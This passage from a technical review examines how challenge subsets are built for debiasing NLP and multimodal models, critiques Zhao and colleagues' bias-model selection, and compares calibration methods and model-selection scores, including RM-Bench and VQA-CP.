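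The solvers score close to zero on the Challenge Set because of how the set is defined, so these scores don't measure how hard the questions are. When Clark, Cowhey and colleagues gave the retrieval solver a different collection of sentences, its score rose from 1% to 20%, not far below the 25% expected from guessing. The same caution applies to debiasing when a candidate bias model is also used to split the data, because its accuracy on the challenge subset is then zero by construction.

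Other systems also did no better than guessing on the Challenge Set, although most scored between 50% and 61% on the Easy Set. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues say this is partly because nearly all of them first retrieved sentences in the same simple way, and so shared the splitting model's weakness. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, found that the sentence collection often contained enough information to answer these questions. When people picked out the relevant sentences, a neural model's accuracy rose by 42 points. Many of the questions were therefore difficult because the relevant sentences were hard to find, rather than because they required especially hard reasoning.

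### What else lands in the challenge subset

The splitting model can also disagree with the recorded label because the label is wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the shortcut predicts the true label for 90% of examples, and annotators record the wrong label for a random 5%. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Label recorded correctly | Label recorded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut predicts the true label | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 (easy) | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 (challenge) |
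| Shortcut predicts the wrong label | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 (challenge) | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 (easy) |

The share of the challenge subset with wrong labels is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32%

Only 0.6% of the examples in the easy subset are mislabeled. Label errors hardly matter for the development data as a whole, but they affect almost a third of the challenge subset, which is used for selection. A perfect main model would score just 68% on the challenge subset, and a model that always gave the opposite of the shortcut's answer would score 100%.

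In general, if a is the shortcut's accuracy on true labels and e is the rate of label errors, the share is

ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e))

The problem gets worse as the shortcut becomes more reliable. With e still at 5%, wrong labels make up about 10% of the challenge subset when a is 0.67 and exactly half of it when a is 0.95. This calculation assumes that errors are random, but annotators who skim an example may be misled by the same cue as the model, and their errors then tend to fall in the easy subset.

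Ambiguous examples often end up in the challenge subset for a similar reason. If reasonable people disagree about whether a hypothesis is neutral or a contradiction, the recorded label is partly chance, and the shortcut will often predict a different one. Other examples are difficult, and a main model can do better on these because it is more accurate in general, without relying any less on the shortcut. Challenge accuracy therefore reflects general ability and tolerance of label noise as well as debiasing, and a difference between two candidates could come from any of the three.

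### What a correct answer on an easy example shows

A different problem with the easy subset is that a main model can get an easy example right without using the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, measured how often this might happen on MNLI and FEVER. They compared an ordinary BERT main model with two kinds of bias model, a BERT given only the hypothesis or claim and a tiny BERT given the full input. They looked only at examples that both the main model and the bias model classified correctly.

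For each example, the researchers deleted one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the true label fell, which shows how much the model depends on that word. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' lists of score drops, which is close to 1 when both models depend on the same words. They chose a cut-off for low similarity that fitted the judgements of two people, who assessed whether the models had used similar evidence in 1,000 examples.

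In three of the four combinations of dataset and bias model, the main model relied on different words from the bias model in about a third of the examples. With the tiny BERT on FEVER, it did so in close to half. In one MNLI example, the bias model predicted "contradiction" mainly because of the word "never" in the hypothesis, while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked". Such differences were most common when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When the premise contradicted the hypothesis, the two models mostly used the same cues.

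For the partial-input models, Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared only the words of the hypothesis or claim. A main model that used the same hypothesis words but also drew on the premise would count as similar, so the real difference may be larger. But they point out that a main model that relies on different words could be using a different shortcut. They conclude that giving less weight to every easy example wastes training data.

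The main model can achieve high accuracy on the easy subset whether it relies on the shortcut or ignores it. A correct answer on a properly labelled challenge example is more informative for selection, because the main model's prediction must differ from the shortcut's.

### Current uses in multimodal benchmarks

Benchmark designers now often use the division to remove easy questions. A question about an image counts as easy if a model can answer it from the text alone. *MMGist* (2026) reports that language models given only the text reach 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The first step in building MMMU-Pro, a revised version of MMMU, was to remove the questions that text-only models answered correctly.

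Lucky guesses can make a question look easy, so designers ask each question more than once. MMGist collects eight answers per question. *CaptionQA* (2025) describes a filter that asks a text-only model each question ten times, shuffling the options each time, and discards the question if accuracy is more than slightly above chance. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the images, and passed 67 of them at least once but only 4 every time. Dividing the tasks after a single attempt would have classed many of them as easy because of lucky guesses.

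Removing questions that text-only models can answer necessarily lowers text-only scores, so a drop in those scores doesn't show that the remaining questions test vision. Brown and colleagues therefore compare their filtering with removing the same number of questions at random. They used statistics about the answers to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, then tested a video model they had trained on similar questions. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. Comparing a text classifier's challenge subset with a random subset of equal size would likewise show how much of a result comes from the division itself.

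### Reward models and style

A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually so that training can steer the language model towards answers people prefer. The typical shortcut for a reward model is to rely on style, so longer and more elaborately formatted answers tend to get higher scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a correct answer a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

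RM-Bench contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts. A language model rewrote the answers so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. Three pairs are easy because the correct answer has the more elaborate style, three are hard because the incorrect answer does, and three have matching styles. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, chose the correct answer in only 46.6% of the hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

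This construction avoids most of the contamination described above. Every prompt contributes equally to the easy and hard pairs, so difficult prompts and wrong labels are equally common in both. Any difference in accuracy between them must come from style, or from something the rewriting changed by accident. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses this difference to test whether debiasing a reward model has worked. The method requires changing the shortcut without changing the correct answer, which is easier for formatting than for negation.

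Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, used the hard pairs from RM-Bench and a set of style conflicts taken from human votes between chatbot answers. Before debiasing, five reward models averaged 52.5% on the RM-Bench pairs and 32.8% on the pairs from human votes. The models may follow style more closely on real conversations. Part of the gap could also come from mistaken votes. If a voter picks the plainer answer by mistake when the more elaborate one is better, the pair looks like a conflict between style and quality and enters the challenge set with the wrong label.

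## Choosing the bias model by challenge accuracy: the 2022 procedure and its results

Zhao and colleagues use challenge accuracy to decide how large a bias model should be. They argue that no single size suits every shortcut, because some are harder to learn than others, so they choose a separate bias model for each.

### The procedure

They study five shortcuts, two in FEVER (claim only and evidence only) and three in MNLI (all hypothesis words in the premise, hypothesis as a subsequence of the premise, and negation). For each shortcut, they take four steps:

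1. Collect the training examples that have the shortcut. Using only these examples reduces the influence of other shortcuts.
2. Train six candidate bias models on this biased training set.
3. Train a BERT-base main model with each candidate, using the product of experts.
4. Measure each main model's accuracy on the challenge subset, and keep the bias model that produced the highest score.

Five of the candidates are BERT models (tiny, mini, small, medium and base) with about 4 million to 110 million parameters. The largest is the same size as the main model. The sixth is the simple model from earlier papers, which is logistic regression on hand-written features for MNLI and a small neural network for FEVER.

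For MNLI, a program builds the biased training set by searching for examples with the feature. For FEVER, Zhao and colleagues run the same BERT-base that divides the development data on the training claims alone and keep the examples it classifies correctly. The bias model is therefore never trained on examples where the claim alone suggests the wrong label, which pushes it towards very confident predictions. BERT-base was also trained on these examples, so it may classify some of them correctly because it memorised them.

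The procedure requires a lot of compute for models of this size. With five shortcuts, six candidates and three runs per combination, it involves training 90 main models. At the one hour per epoch that Zhao and colleagues report, this takes about 430 hours on a single GPU.

### Which bias models won

The table shows the main model's challenge accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation. The best result for each shortcut is in bold.

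| Bias model | Claim only | Evidence only | All words in premise | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.53 ± 0.48 | 88.10 ± 0.79 | 28.60 ± 5.51 | 14.40 ± 4.44 | 77.15 ± 0.47 |
| Simple model | 87.78 ± 0.24 | 94.18 ± 1.21 | 38.87 ± 1.77 | 26.47 ± 2.86 | **77.69 ± 1.01** |
| BERT-tiny | 86.89 ± 0.79 | **96.03 ± 1.37** | **45.27 ± 3.19** | 29.53 ± 3.87 | 77.06 ± 0.77 |
| BERT-mini | 86.81 ± 0.55 | 94.97 ± 1.21 | 43.03 ± 3.78 | **33.77 ± 4.17** | 75.18 ± 1.10 |
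| BERT-small | 87.67 ± 0.12 | 94.44 ± 0.79 | 40.67 ± 1.70 | 30.70 ± 7.64 | 73.29 ± 0.16 |
| BERT-medium | 87.15 ± 0.73 | 94.44 ± 2.10 | 36.80 ± 0.85 | 27.13 ± 1.35 | 72.37 ± 1.40 |
| BERT-base | **89.82 ± 0.89** | 93.92 ± 0.92 | 37.77 ± 5.20 | 29.93 ± 5.20 | 60.84 ± 2.89 |

Four different bias models win on the five shortcuts. This supports the claim that no single size is best, but several of the winning margins are within the variation between runs. All six candidates beat ordinary training on every shortcut except negation.

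Much of the improvement comes from debiasing itself rather than from the choice of bias model. On the word-overlap shortcut, debiasing with the simple model raises accuracy by 10.3 points, and choosing BERT-tiny adds another 6.4. On the subsequence shortcut, the simple model gains 12.1 points, and choosing the bias model adds 7.3. The choice adds about 2 points on each of the two FEVER shortcuts and nothing on negation, where the simple model is the one chosen.

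The negation results are also the clearest case of a bias model being too strong. The main model gets 77% of the challenge examples right without any debiasing, so there is little to correct. With BERT-base as the bias model, accuracy falls by 16.3 points. A bias model that large can probably learn from the negation examples what a real contradiction looks like, so the main model no longer learns it.

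Even the best bias models leave the main model wrong on most of the challenge examples for word overlap and subsequence.

### Combining the chosen bias models

A main model trained to avoid one shortcut can still use others. For each task, Zhao and colleagues therefore add the logits (raw scores that are converted into probabilities) of the chosen bias models to those of the main model during training. They compare this method with ordinary training and three other debiasing methods.

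| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.78 | 63.05 ± 3.07 | 86.10 | 58.34 ± 2.22 | 65.26 ± 0.77 |
| Product of experts, simple bias model | 83.52 | 67.07 ± 1.27 | 86.26 | 59.93 ± 0.81 | 64.93 ± 1.27 |
| Reweighting | 83.89 | 65.10 ± 2.75 | 85.20 | 58.86 ± 1.09 | 64.79 ± 0.57 |
| Self-distillation | 84.74 | 70.51 ± 0.63 | 85.13 | 55.65 ± 0.56 | 62.55 ± 0.53 |
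| Product of experts, chosen bias models | 81.46 | 70.58 ± 1.10 | 93.33 | 69.08 ± 2.02 | 73.46 ± 1.70 |

On HANS, the chosen bias models beat self-distillation by 0.07 points, or about 21 of the 30,000 examples. This is effectively a tie, and MNLI accuracy is 3.3 points lower, though Zhao and colleagues describe the HANS result as outperforming a more sophisticated method. On FEVER-Symmetric, the chosen models beat ordinary training by 10.7 points on version 1 and 8.2 on version 2.

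An appendix gives HANS results for debiasing against one MNLI shortcut at a time. Debiasing for word overlap raised accuracy from 63.05% to 65.39%, and debiasing for subsequences raised it to 63.65%. Debiasing for negation lowered it to 59.93%, although HANS has no negation words in its hypotheses. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the drop or report a combined model that leaves negation out. A developer without HANS couldn't know to leave it out.

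The word-overlap result also raises doubts about the selection procedure. BERT-tiny beat logistic regression by 6.4 points on the challenge subset but did worse on HANS, the test set it was supposed to help with (65.39% against 67.07%), and on MNLI (80.0% against 83.5%). The two runs may not be fully comparable, because the appendix describes applying the bias model only to examples that have the shortcut, and the paper doesn't say whether the other experiments did the same.

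### What the comparison leaves open

The final comparison cannot show how much of the FEVER improvement comes from choosing the bias model. The combined model differs from the product-of-experts baseline in the size, training and weighting of its bias models, and it also covers a second shortcut. Training with a small claim-only network gives 90.25% on FEVER's development data in the experiment on bias-model size but 86.26% when a similar network serves as the baseline, so these other differences matter. A fairer baseline would combine two small networks trained on the same biased training sets.

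The paper mentions "weighted bias logits" for FEVER but does not report the weights or how they were chosen. Such a weight works like the factor in the learned-mixin method. A weight of 0 switches the bias model off, and a weight of 2 turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into about 0.94 and 0.06. The weight is as powerful a setting as those that other researchers tuned on HANS.

The self-distillation baseline may also be too weak on FEVER. In Zhao and colleagues' rerun, it scored below ordinary training on both versions of FEVER-Symmetric. Utama and colleagues, who proposed the method, reported 60.5% and 66.2%, both above their own figures for ordinary training. The learning rate is one possible cause. Zhao and colleagues say they used Utama and colleagues' default settings for FEVER and give a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but Utama and colleagues used that rate for MNLI and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for FEVER.

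#### Accuracy on easy examples

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on the challenge subset and on the whole development set, but not on the easy subset. For the MNLI shortcuts, accuracy on the easy examples has almost no effect on the overall figure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's counts show that only about 0.5% of MNLI's training examples are easy for word overlap. If the development data is similar, a main model could get all of its easy examples wrong and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

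The same count suggests the debiasing has side effects. With BERT-tiny as the bias model for word overlap, MNLI accuracy falls by 3.8 points. Overlap examples are too rare to account for this, so most of the new errors must be on examples without the shortcut. A bias model trained only on overlap pairs has no basis for its predictions on other pairs. If those predictions enter the loss, they distort what the main model learns.

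#### Where the challenge examples came from

Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of challenge examples or which of them came from test data. At the rate McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found, MNLI's development data should contain only six or seven challenge examples for word overlap. Averages over three runs on seven examples can only move in steps of 4.8 points, yet the reported averages include 36.80, 37.77 and 38.87, which are closer together than that. Either Zhao and colleagues used a much looser rule for word overlap or they took the examples from a larger source.

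The challenge examples may have come from HANS, whose 15,000 non-entailed examples all fit the paper's description of "test examples" that have the feature but not the expected label. The scores are also compatible with this. If ordinary training gave 28.6% on the non-entailed half of HANS and 97.5% on the entailed half, the average would be exactly the 63.05% that Zhao and colleagues report, and Sanh and colleagues measured a similar 98.1% for BERT on the entailed half. This evidence is circumstantial, but if the challenge examples did come from HANS, the HANS results are oracle results.

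The evidence-only challenge set seems to be very small. All seven averages in that column, and their standard deviations, match whole numbers of correct answers out of 126 examples. At that size, BERT-tiny leads BERT-mini by between one and two examples.

#### The rise on FEVER

The chosen bias models raise accuracy on FEVER's ordinary development data from 86.1% to 93.3%, which halves the number of errors. Debiasing normally lowers this accuracy. The product of experts reduced it from 85.8% to 83.3% in Utama and colleagues' experiments, and from 85.6% to 82.0% in Sanh and colleagues'. RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, reaches 88.9% in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), and 92.2% without the "not enough information" examples.

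One contributing factor could be that the labels have different frequencies in FEVER's training and development data. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, use this difference to explain why some of their debiased models do slightly better than ordinarily trained ones. A bias model can shift how often the main model predicts each label, and the shift may happen to suit the development data. But the largest rise is only 0.4 points in their results and 2.3 points in Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, both well short of 7 points.

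In Zhao and colleagues' results, the rise appears with every evidence-only bias model, from the small network to BERT-base. These models give between 92.0% and 93.4%, while the five BERT models for the claim-only shortcut give between 83.6% and 86.9%. The rise therefore seems to come from the evidence-only set-up rather than the size of the bias model, though an error in handling the data would also fit this pattern. Zhao and colleagues note only that performance does not fall.

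Whatever the cause, the rise affects how the challenge results should be interpreted. With BERT-tiny as the evidence-only bias model, accuracy rises by 7.9 points on the challenge subset and by 7.3 points on the whole development set. The main model has improved almost equally everywhere, whereas removing a shortcut should help mainly on the challenge subset.

#### Repeated figures

The appendix tables for subsequence and negation contain a copying error. In the rows for ordinary training and logistic regression, the two MNLI columns show 86.10 and 88.10, then 92.47 and 94.18. These are the FEVER figures from the evidence-only experiment, with the same standard deviations. The error remains in Zhao and colleagues' published conference paper.

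The paper gives the correct MNLI figures for ordinary training elsewhere, but not those for logistic regression on these two shortcuts. Since logistic regression was chosen for negation, the paper doesn't show how much that choice reduced ordinary accuracy. The challenge figures in the affected rows don't match any FEVER results, so they may well be correct.

### Earlier work on the size of the bias model

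Sanh and colleagues published a comparison of bias models of different sizes in December 2020, two years before Zhao and colleagues' conference paper, using several of the same BERT models. Zhao and colleagues don't cite it, and they wrongly claim that their paper "is the first that investigates the effect of the bias model size".

Sanh and colleagues found that increasing the bias model's size at first improves accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS while slightly lowering accuracy on MNLI, but that beyond some size MNLI accuracy drops sharply. Their explanation is that a larger bias model is confident and correct on more examples and makes fewer confident mistakes, which leaves the main model less to learn from.

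They also tested whether a small model can learn more than one shortcut. They trained BERT-tiny on all of MNLI and examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation word in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, most with high word overlap. One small model had learned both shortcuts, so a developer may not need a separate bias model for each.

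Zhao and colleagues add the comparison by shortcut and a rule for choosing the bias model. Sanh and colleagues compared sizes directly on MNLI and HANS but offered no way to choose without HANS.

With a large bias model, BERT-medium, Sanh and colleagues' main model fell to 28% on MNLI. Zhao and colleagues' main model still scored 82% with BERT-medium as the bias model for word overlap. The difference is probably due to the bias model's training data. Sanh and colleagues trained it on everything the main model saw, while Zhao and colleagues used only examples with the shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted about 2,400 such examples for word overlap in MNLI, which is too few for a large model to learn much of the task.

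Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych rely on this effect in their work on unknown biases. Their bias model is a full BERT-base trained for three epochs on only 2,000 random MNLI examples. In nine of ten runs, it scored 79–85% on development examples that a word-overlap classifier gets right and 56–59% on the rest. The other run failed to train. To set the number of examples and epochs, Utama and colleagues looked for a bias model with 60–70% accuracy on training examples it had not seen and a confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions. This rule needs no challenge subset and lets researchers control capacity through the amount of training data as well as model size.

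Other papers had also found that strong bias models cause problems. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) first trained a smaller model on its own, froze it and used it as the bias model. They chose smaller models that performed well by themselves and had at most half the main model's parameters. This approach always gave poor results, sometimes close to random guessing, probably because the smaller model had learned far more than the shortcut. They solved this by training both models together, with a method that discourages them from learning the same things. When they gave both models the same capacity, the result was often worse than no debiasing.

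Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues use a weak model differently in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019). They find the training examples that the weak model never learns, or learns and then forgets, and train BERT again on those examples. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% when they found the examples with a bag-of-words classifier, and to 68.9% when they used BERT itself. A second round of training on the same number of random examples gave 63.6%. The weaker model worked better here, but the difference was small compared with the gain from either.

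In a more recent approach, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the bias model on the main model's shallow layers instead of using a separate model, and train the two together (*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*).

### Calibrating the bias model

Xiong and colleagues keep the usual small bias model but calibrate its probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are correct, so labels given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The product of experts depends on calibration because, at the optimum, the main model's probability for each label is proportional to the label's true probability given the whole input, divided by the bias model's probability for that label. If the bias model misjudges how reliable the shortcut is, the division corrects too much or too little for the shortcut.

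Suppose two labels, A and B, are equally common, and a shortcut indicates A with 80% reliability. In one example, the rest of the input favours A by 60 to 40. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label, the probability of A given both is

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.86

With two labels, the main model predicts A only if this number is higher than the bias model's probability for A. A calibrated bias model gives 0.80, so the main model predicts A, as the rest of the input suggests. An overconfident bias model that gives 0.95 makes the main model overcorrect and predict B.

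An underconfident bias model causes the opposite error. If the rest of the input favours B by 65 to 35, the probability of A given the whole input is 0.68. The main model correctly predicts B if the bias model gives A a probability of 0.80, but if the bias model gives A only 0.60, the main model predicts A and still follows the shortcut.

Xiong and colleagues prove, for two labels, that once the calibration error passes a threshold, debiasing gets worse as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the correct label is itself uncertain, as it often is in language inference, where people disagree about many examples. They also prove that the main model departs from the best in-distribution prediction exactly when the bias model gives that prediction a higher probability than the whole input justifies. This fits Zhao and colleagues' remark that overconfident bias models can hurt ordinary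 accuracy.

They tried two corrections. Temperature scaling divides the bias model's logits by a single learned number, which changes its confidence but never its predicted label. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to the log probabilities and can change the predicted label as well. Both need only ordinary labelled data, not a challenge subset. These are the results for the product of experts, with a bias model that uses word-overlap features for MNLI and the claim for FEVER:

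| Bias model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | FEVER-Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not calibrated | 82.8 | 68.1 ± 3.4 | 84.0 | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 65.9 ± 0.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.9 | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 82.0 | 63.3 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 0.8 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 84.1 | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 87.1 | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 0.8 |

With Dirichlet calibration, a small fixed bias model matches the 70.6% HANS accuracy of the bias models Zhao and colleagues chose, and it scores higher on MNLI (84.1% versus 81.5%). Zhao and colleagues' results are better on FEVER-Symmetric, but they also include the unexplained rise on FEVER.

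The comparison of sizes is also hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues did not calibrate their bias models, and models of different sizes usually differ in confidence as well as in what they have learned. BERT-tiny may have done best on word overlap because it captured the shortcut better, or because its confidence suited the product of experts. Calibrating every candidate before comparing them would help separate these explanations.

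There is some disagreement about whether a bias model should be confident. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych chose a very confident one because they thought it would identify shortcut examples better. When Xiong and colleagues calibrated a bias model built the same way, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS and from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI. This favours calibration, although Xiong and colleagues had no development set for HANS and, for this experiment, followed earlier work in selecting models on the test set.

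Better calibration may explain only part of the gains, because the bias model's accuracy also changed. Xiong and colleagues report in their appendix that Dirichlet calibration raised the word-overlap bias model's accuracy on the training data from 54.8% to 69.9%. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, so it better isolates the effect of calibration. Its gains on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric are between 0.5 and 1.3 points.

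Calibration does not always help. It lowered HANS accuracy for the learned-mixin method, which already adjusts the bias model's influence for each example. The hypothesis-only bias model for MNLI was underconfident, and calibrating it reduced MNLI accuracy slightly, as the theory predicts. Results were inconsistent on image classification, where the bias model used only small patches of each picture. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bird, so errors in the bias model's confidence matter less in this task.

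## Which score to select on

Zhao and colleagues select the candidate whose main model has the highest accuracy on challenge examples, regardless of its accuracy on easy ones. A main model can achieve high challenge accuracy by contradicting the shortcut, which is no better than following it. Other scores also include accuracy on easy examples, but they don't all select the same model.

### Three models and four scores

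Suppose the development data for a two-class task has 900 easy and 100 challenge examples. Model A relies heavily on the shortcut, model B relies on it less, and model C always gives the opposite of the shortcut's answer.

| Model | Easy | Challenge | Overall | Mean of easy and challenge | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 50% | **92.3%** | 73.5% | 50% |
| B | 92% | 75% | 90.3% | **83.5%** | **75%** |
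| C | 0% | **100%** | 10.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

Model A has the highest overall accuracy because 90% of the examples are easy. Model C has the highest challenge accuracy, even though it has learned only the shortcut. Model B has the highest mean and the highest minimum of the easy and challenge accuracies. Models like C do occur. For example, Sanh and colleagues' largest bias model led the main model to reverse the overlap shortcut.

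A fourth score uses smaller groups. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, sort the development examples into K × K cells, where K is the number of classes. An example's cell depends on its true label y and the label s that the splitting model predicts. They average the accuracies of the cells, so a small cell counts as much as a large one:

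cell average = (1/K²) · Σ accuracy(y, s)

With two classes, there are two easy cells and two challenge cells. If each model is equally accurate on both labels within each subset, the cell average equals the mean, and B again scores best. Tsirigotis and colleagues also used the lowest cell accuracy, which they found more suitable than the average for tasks with few classes.

### How much contradicting the shortcut pays

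On a challenge example, the shortcut's label is wrong by definition. With K classes, a model that rules out this label and guesses among the others is right with probability 1/(K − 1), which is 100% for two classes, 50% for three and 11% for ten. This is always better than guessing among all the labels, which is right with probability 1/K, but the difference is tiny when there are many classes.

MNLI's word-overlap challenge subset contains no entailments, so a model can gain there just by avoiding that label, without detecting the shortcut. If a developer subtracts a constant from a finished model's raw score for "entailment", some answers switch from "entailment" to another label. On the challenge subset, all of those answers were wrong, so accuracy can only rise or stay the same. A model that never answered "entailment" and guessed between the other two labels would score 50%, higher than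 the main model's score with any of Zhao and colleagues' six bias models.

A bias model could therefore win the comparison by making the main model predict "entailment" less often. The bias model that won on word overlap also gave the lowest ordinary accuracy on MNLI, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Accuracy on the easy overlap examples, which Zhao and colleagues left out, would help settle this. The negation subset has the same weakness for the label "contradiction". A trained model divides the FEVER data, so those subsets can contain all three labels, and avoiding a single label is less likely to help there.

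### What each score assumes about the test data

Overall accuracy, challenge accuracy and the mean are all versions of one formula:

score = w · (easy accuracy) + (1 − w) · (challenge accuracy)

For overall accuracy, w is the share of easy examples in the development data. For the mean it is 0.5, and for challenge accuracy it is 0. If accuracy within each subset stays the same on new data, choosing w amounts to guessing how often the shortcut will be right on that data. Selecting by challenge accuracy alone suits data in which the shortcut is always wrong, and model C would be the best choice for such data. In the example, B scores highest for any w between about 0.21 and 0.83, so a developer doesn't need to know w precisely.

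The cell average fits the same formula if accuracy is the same in all the cells of a subset. Of the K² cells, K are easy, so the challenge cells have a combined weight of

(K² − K)/K² = (K − 1)/K

This is 1/2 for two classes, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten. It is also how often the shortcut would be wrong if the labels were equally common and its prediction carried no information about them. These conditions reasonably describe data in which the shortcut no longer works.

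The large weight on challenge examples doesn't make the cell average favour models that contradict the shortcut. Any model that bases its answers only on the shortcut's prediction has an expected cell average of exactly 1/K, whether it follows the shortcut, contradicts it or guesses. For each predicted label s, the model's probabilities of giving each answer add up to one, so its expected accuracies on the K cells with that s also add up to one. The total over all K² cells is therefore K, and the average is 1/K. For example, a model that contradicts the shortcut and guesses among the other labels scores 1/(K − 1) on the challenge cells, and multiplying this by their weight gives 1/K. The mean of easy and challenge accuracy doesn't have this property with more than two classes. With three, it gives 50% to a model that follows the shortcut and 25% to one that contradicts it and guesses.

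The cell average can still favour a model that avoids one label. Under the overlap rule, s is always "entailment", which leaves three cells, two of them challenge cells. A model that never answers "entailment" but distinguishes the other two labels perfectly has a cell average of 67% and a mean of 50%. A model that gets 95% of the entailments and 30% of the other examples right has a lower cell average, 52%, but a higher mean, 62.5%. Which model is better depends on how common entailments will be and whether the difference between "neutral" and "contradiction" matters. On HANS, which combines those two labels into one, the model that never answers "entailment" would get only the non-entailed half right.

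Small cells are another problem. In a three-class task, each cell contributes a ninth of the score, so one answer in a five-example cell changes the score by 2.2 points. Delzer and Bender found that model selection for image classifiers became unreliable when the validation data had few examples that go against the shortcut (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

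Selecting on the lower of the easy and challenge accuracies suits a developer who has no idea how often the shortcut will hold, because it is the lowest value the weighted formula can give for any w. But most main models do worse on challenge examples, so the minimum is usually just the challenge accuracy. A model with 77% on easy examples and 76% on challenge examples would beat B on the minimum, despite being 15 points worse on easy examples and only one point better on challenge examples.

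*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared similar scores for deciding when to stop training, but calculated them over classes rather than easy and challenge subsets. The paper judged models by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model does worst. Compared with an oracle that selects on worst-group accuracy directly, selecting by accuracy on the worst class gave results 1.8 points lower on average over six datasets, selecting by average accuracy across classes 2.7 points lower, and selecting by overall accuracy 15.0 points lower.

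Much of this advantage may come from correcting for unequal class sizes. MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, is the only one of the six datasets with a shortcut but no marked class imbalance, and the losses there were 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 points. Researchers who have group labels can select on worst-group accuracy itself. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this for every method it compares, including those that don't use group labels in training.

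### Setting a floor on accuracy

Another option is to set a minimum overall accuracy close to the best candidate's, then select by challenge accuracy among the candidates that meet it. If the minimum is two points below A's 92.3%, B barely qualifies and is selected. If it is one point below, only A qualifies. C qualifies in neither case. The developer should fix the minimum before seeing the results; otherwise, it becomes another setting to tune.

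A floor on overall accuracy works only if the shortcut applies to much of the data. Word-overlap examples are so rare in MNLI that a model could probably get all the easy ones wrong and still stay above a floor set one point below the best overall accuracy. For rare shortcuts, the floor needs to be on accuracy on the easy subset.

### VQA-CP, a benchmark that rewarded contradiction

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and chooses from a list of a thousand or more possible answers. A common shortcut is to answer from the question alone, for example saying "tennis" whenever a question begins with "what sport". VQA-CP is a benchmark meant to penalise this shortcut. Its creators sorted the examples in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 question types by the first few words of the question. They then grouped the examples by question type and answer, and assigned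 whole groups at random to the training or test data. An answer that is common for a question type in training therefore tends to be rare for that type in the test data.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that the training and test distributions of answers in VQA-CP are close to inverses. If the usual training answer to a type of question is "no", answering "yes" will do well on the test. Most published methods exploited this, deliberately or not. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so almost all papers selected their models on the test set, which favoured settings that inverted the training answers.

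Researchers also retrained their models on VQA v2 to measure in-distribution accuracy, which hid the damage. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers. This makes the answers more balanced, so a method that works by inverting their frequencies has much less effect.

To show how much these practices could inflate scores, Teney and colleagues built several simple baselines:

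- **Random answers:** draws an answer according to how often each one occurs in training for that question type.
- **Random answers, inverted:** does the same with the inverse of those frequencies, after dropping very rare answers.
- **Top answer masked:** trains an ordinary model, then always rejects its highest-scoring answer and gives the next one.
- **Random-image penalty:** also trains the model on questions paired with the wrong image and penalises it for giving the original answer. A setting, λ, controls the strength of the penalty.

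They held out 8,000 training examples to measure in-distribution accuracy without retraining.

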